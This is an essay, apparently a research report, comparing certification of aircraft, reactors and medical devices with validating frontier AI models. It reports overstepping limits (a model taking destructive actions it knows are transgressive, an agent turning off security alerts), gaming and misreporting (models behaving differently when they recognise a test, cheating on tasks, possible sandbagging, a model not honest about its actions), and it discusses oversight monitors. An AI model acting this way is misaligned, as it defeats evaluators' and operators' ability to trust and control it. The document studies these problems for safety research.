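- Anthropic built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. As Vishwarupe and colleagues report, it found signs that the model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from one programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.
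- Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive while it takes them.
- Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and ran their tests again. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes their finding that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse.

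These results are like readings from a pressure gauge, which shows a reactor operator the current pressure in a pipe. To find out what the pressure would be after a pump failed, engineers need equations or an experiment. Anthropic's tool likewise shows what happens inside the model only in cases that somebody has run. In the suppression experiment, the researchers went further by changing a suspected cause and observing the effect, but they still had to run each case to learn the result.

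Tools that read a network's internal state are also hard to calibrate. An engineer can check a pressure gauge against a known pressure, but nobody has independent knowledge of a network's internal state. As a rough check, readings that indicate a model recognizes a test are common in tests and rare in real conversations. That is decent evidence that the tool measures something real, though it doesn't show how much the tool misses.

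Even so, good behaviour in a test deserves more weight if the model's internal activity shows no sign that it recognised the test. Checking for this takes little extra time, since Anthropic already publishes the results of such checks with its new models. But using interpretability to predict behaviour in untested cases is a research problem, and nobody can reliably say when it will be solved.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe another approach, building the system so that a simple model is enough. Engineers define a region of operation in which the system stays safe and add a guard that keeps it there. Reactor operators, for example, watch a few flows, temperatures and pressures without tracking every detail of the core. An AI system that managed the cooling could work under the same limits, and engineers would know that the guard would shut the plant down at a certain temperature without having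 to understand the AI's weights.

Designers can sometimes rule out a hazard altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and that this is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, an AI agent without access to a company's bank account can't empty it. This approach works where a few measurements can define what is safe, as they can for a cooling system. Nobody knows which few measurements would show that an AI system is doing safe research on its own successor.

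### A record of use

Use in the field reveals failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the fault in DePuy's metal hip implant. A record of use also gives engineers good reason to trust a new design that closely resembles an old one, but much less reason to trust the first of a kind. TerraPower has no such record for its Kemmerer reactor, and Airbus had none for digital controls in airline service before the A320.

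AI systems accumulate use far faster than aircraft or reactors. Suppose people gave a hypothetical AI assistant 100 million tasks a day. It would complete 4.9 billion tasks in seven weeks. If someone checked every task and found no catastrophic failures, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of such a failure below about 1 in 1.6 billion per task.

Most of those tasks would be ordinary, such as correcting an essay or finding a bug. If one task in a million gave the assistant the power to do something large and irreversible, the record would contain only 4,900 such tasks. If none of them failed, they would support an upper limit of about one in 1,600 on the failure rate for tasks of that kind. An action that nobody has yet allowed an AI system to take would not appear in the record.

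An operating record also applies only to the version that produced it. If a company replaces its model every two months, no version will have more than about two months of use as the company's newest model. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, two months without a failure would justify expecting only a 50% chance of another two months without one.

OpenAI researchers have proposed a way to transfer some of this experience. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. The company can then see how the new model would have responded to requests that people made. Once it has the logs, it could replay a very large number of conversations in days.

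The replay is not a perfect copy of real use. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages of a conversation, the rest still showed which family of models wrote it. These traces affected how much the conversation looked like a test to other models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a related warning from OpenAI. If an AI agent asks for a file during a replay, a program has to invent the reply, and the model may notice inconsistencies. A replay also can't show what the person would have done next, so it reveals more about single answers than about long projects.

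A company can also build up experience deliberately, by giving a system small, reversible jobs and then gradually larger ones. This produces better evidence than replaying old conversations because the consequences are real. But each stage has to last long enough for failures to appear, and a new version of the system would have to repeat at least some stages.

### A bounded task and environment

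Unless engineers can list every condition that a system will meet, they can argue only that it was safe in the conditions they tried. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. They find steps 1 to 5 difficult for foundation models, which are general models that companies build into many products, and steps 6 and 7 difficult for anything that uses machine learning.

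| Step | For an aircraft's autopilot | Difficult for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | how the aircraft flies, the weather, the crew, the sensors and how often they fail | foundation models |
| 2. Set the system's requirements | hold the altitude within a given range | foundation models |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | the nose might pitch down without a command | foundation models |
| 4. Set the safety requirements | no single fault may cause a catastrophe | foundation models |
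| 5. Validate the requirements | check that they deal with every hazard, including any that a safeguard adds | foundation models |
| 6. Specify how the system works | state how the autopilot will use its sensors and controls | all learned systems |
| 7. Build and verify it | show that the program meets the specification and the safety requirements | all learned systems |
| 8. Make the assurance case | argue that all the steps together justify flying with it | not singled out, but depends on steps 1 to 7 |

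The two difficulties have different causes. Steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody knows in detail how a learned system works. An autopilot that used a small neural network would have this problem even though its job is clear. Steps 1 to 5 are hard because the developer of a foundation model doesn't know what people will use it for. The same model might help a child with homework and reorganise a company's servers, and these uses have almost no hazards in common.

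Engineers also repeat these steps. If they add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay, they must then consider what would happen if it went off by mistake. The faulty requirements behind MCAS belong to step 5, and they show that even experienced engineers with a well-defined task can miss hazards.

Open-ended instructions give AI developers many more chances to overlook a requirement. Infobae recounts a case in which a user told an AI agent at OpenAI not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the company's monitoring and turned off security alerts. A requirement to leave the alerts on would have been easy to write, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

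A developer can recover most of steps 1 to 5 by validating the system for one job at a time. The company in a race is better placed to do this than the seller of a general chatbot, because it knows which action it wants to take. If it plans to put a system in charge of research on a particular computing cluster, it can describe the cluster, decide what the system may access and ask what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI developers could also choose worst-case events to plan for, like a reactor's design-basis accidents, but doubt that anyone could easily list enough to cover the possibilities.

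This work need not use up much of a company's lead. Steps 1 to 5 describe the job and its dangers, not the weights, so engineers could do most of them before training ends and reuse the results for the next model. In older industries, engineers work on a safety case from the start of a system's design until its retirement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes frontier AI developers for instead finishing a model, testing it and concluding that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. In aerospace, a system is safe because of decisions engineers made during its design, and tests are only part of the argument.

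Although training sets a model's weights, developers choose its training data, tools and permissions, so they do have design decisions of that kind to point to. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for example, changing a model's training to limit what it learns about chemical and biological weapons. A new model may still be able to do things its developers didn't foresee, and they would then have to reopen the hazard analysis when they have the least time for it.

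### Behaviour that stays the same under test

A wing cannot detect that it is in a test rig, so engineers can assume it will bend the same way in flight. Medical devices are mostly similar, although the surgeons and patients in a trial may behave differently from those outside it.

Volkswagen deliberately broke the assumption that a product behaves the same way in testing as in use. Its engineers wrote software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. During the test, the car ran its full pollution controls. On the road, it emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. More laboratory tests would only have produced more clean results. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

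An AI system could learn in training to behave differently when it recognises a test, without anyone having planned it. People wrote the code that made Volkswagen's cars behave differently under test, so investigators could look for that code and ask who was responsible. In a network that learned the behaviour, there would be no separate piece of code to find, and its makers may be as unaware of the behaviour as the regulator.

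#### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues measured evaluation awareness directly by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-source companies did best, with OpenAI's models rising from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

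This only shows what models can do when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer doesn't show whether it recognised the test while working on the original task. Researchers therefore also search models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

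Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

However, written remarks miss much of a model's awareness that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found no sign of this awareness in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2. Yet *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of its recent models. Investigators using interpretability tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The two studies used different tasks, but a lack of remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't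 noticed a test.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The strongest evidence that it does comes from experiments that change the awareness itself. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions against their instructions. Covert actions became rarer, but the models also became more aware of being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added such reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

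A smaller experiment suggests the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When a line added at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

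OpenAI found the opposite pattern when its researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models remarked on being tested in 57–84% of test cases but only 5–23% of real ones. Their results depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions and so had reason to distrust the warning. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

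Other results are weaker or mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode in which it suspected a test, it reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, but decided that the evaluation probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

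These studies show that recognition sometimes changes behaviour a great deal, but nobody can yet predict by how much or in which direction. That's worse for an evaluator than a large but known error, which can be corrected. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If the rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher, the true figure is 25%, so the model passes a test that it should fail.

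They also prove that an average score can't reveal the gap. If half of the situations are test-like and half are realistic, a model that behaves well in all the test-like ones and badly in all the realistic ones averages 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. An evaluator therefore has to measure the two conditions separately, but for some large actions, the evaluator can't measure the real-life condition until the company takes them.

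Capability tests have a similar problem. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to make its deployment more likely or to reduce monitoring. A low score could then reflect either a lack of ability or deliberate underperformance.

#### Substitutes for constancy

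Developers can make their tests more realistic. Anthropic has started building scenarios from real internal transcripts and working infrastructure, though it doesn't consider this enough by itself. OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Evaluators would then need new scenarios for each generation, or about every two months at the pace of the Opus series. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being useful, since models tend to reach the top of the scale within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Aviation engineers, by comparison, can use the same coverage tests for decades.

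Suppressing a model's internal signals that it is being tested takes less time, because researchers can repeat existing tests with the signals turned down. In one experiment cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then changed its internal activity so that it acted during a test as it did with real users. But they had created the difference themselves and knew what to look for. In Opus 4.6, suppression reduced the model's remarks about being tested but had little effect on awareness it didn't express. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have.

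The most convincing substitute is to measure the system in real use, which is how Volkswagen's emissions cheating was exposed. OpenAI's comparison shows that a company can do this for everyday programming. Such measurement adds no delay for a product already on sale, but it would come too late for an irreversible action.

More time may not help without a good substitute for the missing evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Another six months of the same tests would not have given the evaluator better grounds for a verdict.

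### The five features side by side

Nobody has measured how long most of these substitutes take. The times in the last column are rough estimates based on release dates and on how each method works.

| Feature | What it lets evaluators infer | Aircraft, reactors and devices | Frontier AI | Substitute | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | results for one copy hold for the others | strong | strong for frozen weights, but a successor arrives about every two months | keep the old model, or compare the new one with it | a year's freeze costs about 14 index points; a comparison takes weeks |
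| Predictive model | results hold in untested conditions | strong for reactors and airframes, weak for many devices | formulas for average performance, not for particular actions | interpretability, or guards around a simple safe region | weeks with existing tools; unknown for real prediction |
| Operating history | past failure rates hold for future use | strong for derivatives, absent for first designs | huge for ordinary tasks, almost none for large irreversible ones | replay old conversations, or increase responsibility in stages | days for replays; months or more for stages |
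| Bounded task and environment | the argument covers every expected condition | fairly strong, though engineers still miss hazards | weak for general models, better for a single chosen job | validate one job at a time | probably months, mostly before training ends |
| Constancy under test | behaviour in tests continues in use | strong, apart from deliberate cheating | weak, with a gap of unknown size and direction | realistic tests, changes to internal signals, checks on real use | new tests about every two months; no known substitute for a one-time action |

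## Does what AI lacks make the comparison useless?

Whether these gaps make the comparison useless depends on how someone uses it. A company with a year's lead that is planning how to validate a system could use a certification time as a forecast, and expect to need eight years because the Boeing 787 did. It could treat certification times as a minimum, and conclude only that it will need years. It could ignore the durations and copy the work that certifiers require. Or it could make its own estimate and then lengthen it, because projects in these industries often finish later than planned.

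Certification times are useful for forecasting how long AI validation will take only if the two processes are alike in nearly everything that affects time. Copying certification practices requires much less similarity. An AI developer can learn from aviation to list hazards early, however long aircraft take to certify. Using certification times to lengthen AI developers' estimates requires only that these developers are about as optimistic as other planners.

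### The reference class problem

As a forecast, the comparison fails, and it would probably fail even if AI had all the missing evidence. Any new case belongs to many classes of past cases, and the classes give different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An AI system that will run the research on its own successor has something in common with each of these:

| Past case | What the AI system shares with it | What the time covers | Time |
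|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) device | it improves on a product already in use | submission to decision, 2025 average | 141 days |
| De Novo device | nothing quite like it is in use | request to decision, 2025 average | 278 days |
| Clinch River reactor | a failure could harm people far away | application to construction permit | 16 months |
| Boeing 787 | lives depend on its software | application to certificate | 8 years |
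| Long Mott reactors | a failure could harm people far away | first work with the regulator to hoped-for start-up | at least 12 years |

The longest time is about thirty times the shortest, partly because the times are measured between different start and end events. Measuring only the time spent gathering evidence would narrow the range, but companies rarely publish that figure.

A principle for choosing the class would help, and one candidate is how severe a failure would be. Dourado's *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* describes the FAA's "safety continuum", which treats airliners most strictly and smaller private aircraft less strictly. On a similar scale for AI, a chatbot that drafts letters would sit near the lenient end and a system that controls a power grid near the strict end.

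The severity of a failure is a good guide to how much evidence to require, but it doesn't reliably predict how long that evidence takes to gather. A ventilator that stops can kill a patient within minutes, yet engineers could test one on a bench in weeks. A worn hip implant is much less likely to kill anyone, but a trial might need five years to reveal the wear.

Novelty has a more consistent effect on time. A De Novo decision takes about twice as long as a 510(k) decision. The FAA's range is five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five years for a modified one, so the midpoint is 75% higher for a new type. But novelty doesn't fully determine the time either. The 737 MAX 10 was a modified type and took about nine years from its public debut.

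Reversibility is probably the most useful principle for a large AI action. Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to consider how critical the decision to use a system is, as well as how critical the system is. They ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detected it, and whether anyone could then recover. If people can undo a system's mistakes, its developer can deploy it sooner and gather some of the evidence during use. Otherwise the developer has to gather all the evidence before deployment.

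By all three principles, reactors, new airliners and high-risk implants are better comparisons than 510(k) devices for a large, irreversible action by a system with no close predecessor. Their certification times still range from a little over a year to more than a decade. The principles also leave room for self-serving choices. A company with a short lead has an incentive to stress how much its new system resembles the last one, so it should choose the comparison class before it looks at the durations.

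### The argument for a lower bound

Someone who gives up on a forecast might still hope for a minimum. The argument has two premises:

1. Industries with better evidence than AI take years to establish that a system with catastrophic failure modes is safe enough.
2. Frontier AI has worse evidence.
3. Therefore, establishing the same thing for frontier AI would take at least years.

The second premise is well supported. Frontier AI lacks, to some degree, all five features that let certifiers extend test results to untested cases. Regulators see similar problems in much simpler systems. In slides on AI certification, the FAA (2024) warns that testing every range of inputs may be difficult, that repeatable tests may be possible only for AI that no longer changes, and that current practices don't support AI's probabilistic nature.

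But the conclusion also requires a third premise, that worse evidence leads to a longer wait. This is true only if AI developers aim for a similar standard, work at a similar speed and have some method that can eventually succeed. Most of the objections concern these assumptions.

#### Time spent on other things

Manufacturers spend much of a certification programme on things that have little to do with safety, such as designing the product, building factories, negotiating with customers and waiting for parts. A developer that already has a trained AI system could skip most of this.

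The best reply to this objection is that a short lead would be enough only if safety work were a very small share of the total. Fitting the 787's eight years into twelve months would mean showing that seven-eighths of the programme was irrelevant. Individual repairs also suggest that safety work alone can take a long time. GE expected to need about ten months to fix and approve one engine seal, and the 737 MAX was grounded for twenty months, though the pandemic and the loss of trust account for some of that. The objection does rule out eight years as a minimum. One or two years remains a reasonable guess for comparable work, but nobody has published the breakdown of safety work and other work that would confirm it.

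#### A much lower standard

Aviation's target of one failure per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours of testing to demonstrate, but Yudkowsky's careful project needs only a better than 25% chance of success. Three successful trials would be enough to show that, because a system with a 25% chance of success would pass three in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.25³).

But few people outside the company would accept those odds. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, cites the FAA's limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per commercial space launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. This limit suits a one-time AI action better than an hourly rate does, because it applies to a single event. If a failed AI action would kill a million people, the same limit would allow a failure probability of at most one in ten billion.

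Bloomfield and Rushby describe tolerable risk as a social and political question. They note that people have judged deaths caused by self-driving cars a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. If the public treats other AI systems the same way, it will want a stricter standard for them than for people.

A company in a race might answer that the alternative is a rival's system with even worse odds. If that's true, a 25% chance could be the best option available, and the company can learn little from certification times about how long it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can get from everyday reliability to critical reliability by trying harder, because critical systems need different methods of development and justification. A company with a modest target may not need those methods, so it might avoid whole categories of work.

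So the lower bound applies only to AI projects that claim something like the safety of an airliner or a reactor. Even the company with the modest target would need its three trials to be realistic, and it can't make them realistic for an action that it can take only once.

#### AI labour and parallel tests

Thousands of people spend years writing, checking and testing for certification, and AI systems might do much of this work quickly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded projects to automate certification. Bloomfield and Rushby, who took part in one, say that some of the tools are immature but that greater automation is feasible and engineers should embrace it. They also expect language models to help turn informal safety claims into formal statements that software can check. Salvador suggests that a secure testing environment might let developers collect enough data to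 approximate years of FAA or FDA experience.

How much time this would save depends on how much of the work can't be hurried. Suppose validation would take five years. Preparing tests, running them and reviewing the results would take four of those years, and waiting for slow failures to appear and for people to make decisions would take the other one.

| Speed-up of the first four years' work | Time for that work | Total time |
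|---|---|---|
| none | 48 months | 60 months |
| 10 times | 4.8 months | about 17 months |
| 100 times | about half a month | about 12.5 months |

Even with a hundredfold speed-up in the rest of the work, validation would still take more than a year, because the twelve months of waiting would stay the same. But AI may need less waiting than a hip implant does, since some tests can run faster than real time. If the waiting took two months, a tenfold speed-up in the rest would bring the total to about seven months.

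The company would also need evidence that its AI checkers are reliable, though it would need less if their work were something a person or a simple program could verify, such as a mathematical proof. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a proof that a program has no critical defects stronger in principle than statistical testing, because it covers every condition. But someone must first define a critical defect precisely, and nobody knows how to do that for open-ended research. This objection is therefore hard to judge. AI labour could plausibly cut the time needed for some kinds of evidence from years to months, but nobody has measured how much of the work those kinds make up.

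#### Waiting without a method

The other objections imply that validation might take less time than certification, but extra time may also achieve nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks give very little confidence, and that AI evaluators lack the theories to take them "from something measured to something useful".

When engineers complete MC/DC testing of flight software without finding errors, an accepted theory of this kind of testing lets them draw a useful conclusion from what they measured about their tests, for example that all of the program's code can run. If a red team tries 10,000 prompts on a model without causing harm, no accepted theory connects that result to how the model will behave when it runs a research programme, and trying 100,000 prompts wouldn't provide one.

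Other methods might help, but only partly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on neural networks in aviation, cites a systematic review of ways to certify machine learning. The review concluded that formal verification, monitoring during use and limits on a system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

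The lack of an established validation method for AI makes the minimum time longer, because inventing one also takes time, as the FAA's estimate of three to five years for highly critical AI suggests. It also changes how a company should use the estimate. A company that believes it needs two years might spend them repeating its existing tests and finish with little more reason to trust the system.

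Research on methods therefore has to start well before the company has a system to validate. The philosopher Toby Ord drew a similar conclusion from the history of the atomic bomb, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. A project that put off safety research until the last moment would then have very little time for it.

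A company that wants strong assurance about a large, irreversible action should start by assuming that validation will take more than a year, unless it has specific evidence for a shorter time. The certification records don't justify a minimum of five or ten years, or any minimum for a company that would accept a much higher risk.

### Certification as a list of work

Most people who compare AI with these industries are interested in the work, and the objections about time matter much less to them. Salvador's proposal is among the most detailed. It adapts the FAA's type certification to frontier AI, with a hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration, in the FAA's place:

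1. A company reports how much computing it plans to use for a new model. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, it enters the process.
2. Before training, the company applies for permission. It describes the model, forecasts its capabilities, and agrees on safety and security measures.
3. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for deployment, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
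4. After training, the company runs the experiments and a board checks the results. If the model fails, the company can change it or restrict its planned use.
5. Once the board approves the model, the regulator issues a card that states the permitted uses. Inspections, incident reports and periodic tests continue for as long as the model is in use.

The company and the regulator would negotiate a timetable for each project, so Salvador takes only the order of the work from aviation, not its duration. He advises against changing the model in step 4 where possible, because further training would mean repeating a large sample of the tests.

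Salvador grades twelve of the difficulties and calls five "deep", meaning the scheme can't succeed without significant further work. Two of these are central to validation: writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them. The FAA, for instance, requires an emergency way for flight attendants to enter the cockpit because someone realized both pilots might become incapacitated. People have less experience with AI to draw on. Regulators may also assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones, and may consider each threat separately when the danger comes from several together.

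Another serious difficulty is that a company might secretly use a model internally before it is approved. This matters a great deal in a race, where the riskiest step may be letting the model do the company's own research.

In the 2024 proposal, Salvador assumed that a new generation of frontier models would appear every one to two years, but Anthropic has since replaced its Opus models about every two months. The regulator would have to decide which replacements needed a full review. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a related problem in aviation, where the standards are written for documents and approvals in a fixed sequence, while machine learning engineers repeatedly go back and retrain.

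Other papers borrow narrower ideas from safety-critical fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from safety-critical engineering that continuous checks manage a changing system better than a single certificate does, which suits AI because its systems are replaced quickly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes several measures of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, rail signalling and other fields. It includes predictability because a system that fails in expected ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from safety programmes that aviation and nuclear companies joined voluntarily.

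People can also misunderstand what they borrow from other fields. Levy and Perl cite DO-178 and the one-in-a-billion target as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems. But aviation authorities don't measure software against that target, so AI regulators have no measurement to copy.

### The dispute over these analogies

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, criticize AI developers for borrowing too little from other safety-critical industries. They argue that the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, which supporters often cite, is a reason to use them for frontier AI only if developers also adopt those industries' techniques. In one published safety case sketch, they found test evidence placed directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two.

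They don't expect everything to transfer. Formal methods already struggle with modest programs and will probably struggle more with large networks. But they see a use for hazard logs, which record each danger and who is dealing with it, and for the British principle of reducing risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. They also discuss Greenblatt's more sceptical view that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development, and that his criticism applies to documents written afterwards to confirm a decision.

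Bloomfield and Rushby hold a similar position. They accept that the traditional approach is hard to apply to foundation models, but still want developers to use it on representative applications. They found that company and national safety frameworks relied on weak assurance such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model when something went wrong. Only one of the proposals they examined mentioned independent guards that would limit the damage if the model failed.

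Other critics think the differences are too great for such comparisons to help. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and summarizes the objections to doing so. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. They add that software is harder to detect than nuclear material, private companies do much of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and hard to predict. Most of these criticisms concern weapons treaties and international inspectors, so they have little to do with how an engineer shows that a system is safe. The exception is the speed of progress, which makes evidence about any one model go out of date.

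Hatz defends the analogy by pointing to three uses that don't require close similarity. It gives researchers concepts for describing competition between states, provides cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her defence is convincing for those purposes, though her method favours it. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so their authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making. None of the three uses helps estimate how long AI validation would take, so her defence gives no reason to think it will take as long as licensing a reactor.

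### A correction for optimism

A company can also use certification records to correct its own estimate of how long validation will take. This requires less similarity between AI and the other industries than a forecast does, because the correction depends on how people plan, and AI developers are no better than aircraft makers at listing problems they haven't yet found.

In 2018 Boeing expected to wait about two years for the 737 MAX 10 and ended up waiting about eight. The committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning is taking more than twice as long as it planned. If a company estimated three months for validation, it would take about seven months with an overrun like the committee's and a year with one like Boeing's.

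These multipliers are only illustrations. Both projects are well known partly because they ran late, and two crashes of other MAX models caused much of Boeing's delay. A proper correction would need data from many projects, including those that finished on time.

Some reviews finish early, as the NRC's reviews of Clinch River and Kemmerer did. The NRC was scheduling its own work on applications it already had, while Boeing had to find and fix faults it didn't know about when it made its plan. An AI company that runs a fixed set of tests is in a position like the NRC's, so its time estimate may need little correction. It should allow much more time to fix any faults the tests reveal and then test the system again.

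## How long does AI validation take now, and how could a longer need be estimated?

As of January 2026, the most thorough outside assessments typically gave evaluators a few weeks to a few months to test a frontier model, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Developers can test for longer because they have the model throughout training. However, they tend to publish the dates of their decisions rather than their tests, so outsiders have to infer the testing time from those decisions.

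### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling the model out on 3 September, 27 days later. That is less than a fifth of the average time from submission to decision for a 510(k) device.

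OpenAI had tested Astra before those 27 days began, and it spent part of the 27 days on other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, 16 days before the rollout began, mostly describes how the company was rebuilding its research systems. OpenAI had recently paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs had also stopped until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before more of its own staff could use Astra.

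OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision. The new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

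Short tests can therefore catch serious faults if they are common. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 tasks will very probably reveal a fault that appears in 1% of tasks, but it takes about three million to be as sure of finding one that appears once in a million. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI looks for common faults and acts on them, but we can learn very little from it about rare ones.

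Some faults appear only in use. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long-running work after a series of incidents, then turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI explains that a test should resemble real deployment, including how long the model works without stopping. A company can't write tests of this kind until it has let the model do real work.

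### What a pass shows

In a hypothetical example from *Frontier AI Auditing*, an assessor tests a system for three weeks and finds no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding supports an inability argument, which says a system is safe enough because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) thought developers could base safety cases for the systems of that time on such arguments. For much more dangerous systems, they wrote, developers would have to show that safeguards work or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.

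After 7 August, OpenAI could no longer confidently argue that Astra was unable to carry out cyberattacks. A company that wants a system to develop its own successor can hardly make an inability argument, because it chose the system for its abilities. The company needs one of the harder arguments, and Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

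The problem remained two years later. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on restricting what its models can reach. It has to loosen those restrictions when it puts a model to work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI employees can let models used inside the company reach more of the internet, the company's code and its infrastructure. This wider access makes OpenAI depend more on alignment. A system in charge of research would presumably need similar access, so the company would be relying most on alignment, which it doesn't yet fully trust.

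Monitoring helps if a person can still intervene. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. IT之家 also reports a "control room" that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. These times may be short enough to contain a slow intrusion, but a quick and irreversible action could be over before anyone reads the alert.

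### Safety cases before training

AI companies have started to add work that certifiers in older industries would recognise. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Another Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the steps:

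1. The training team writes a case that covers how it trains the model to be aligned, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
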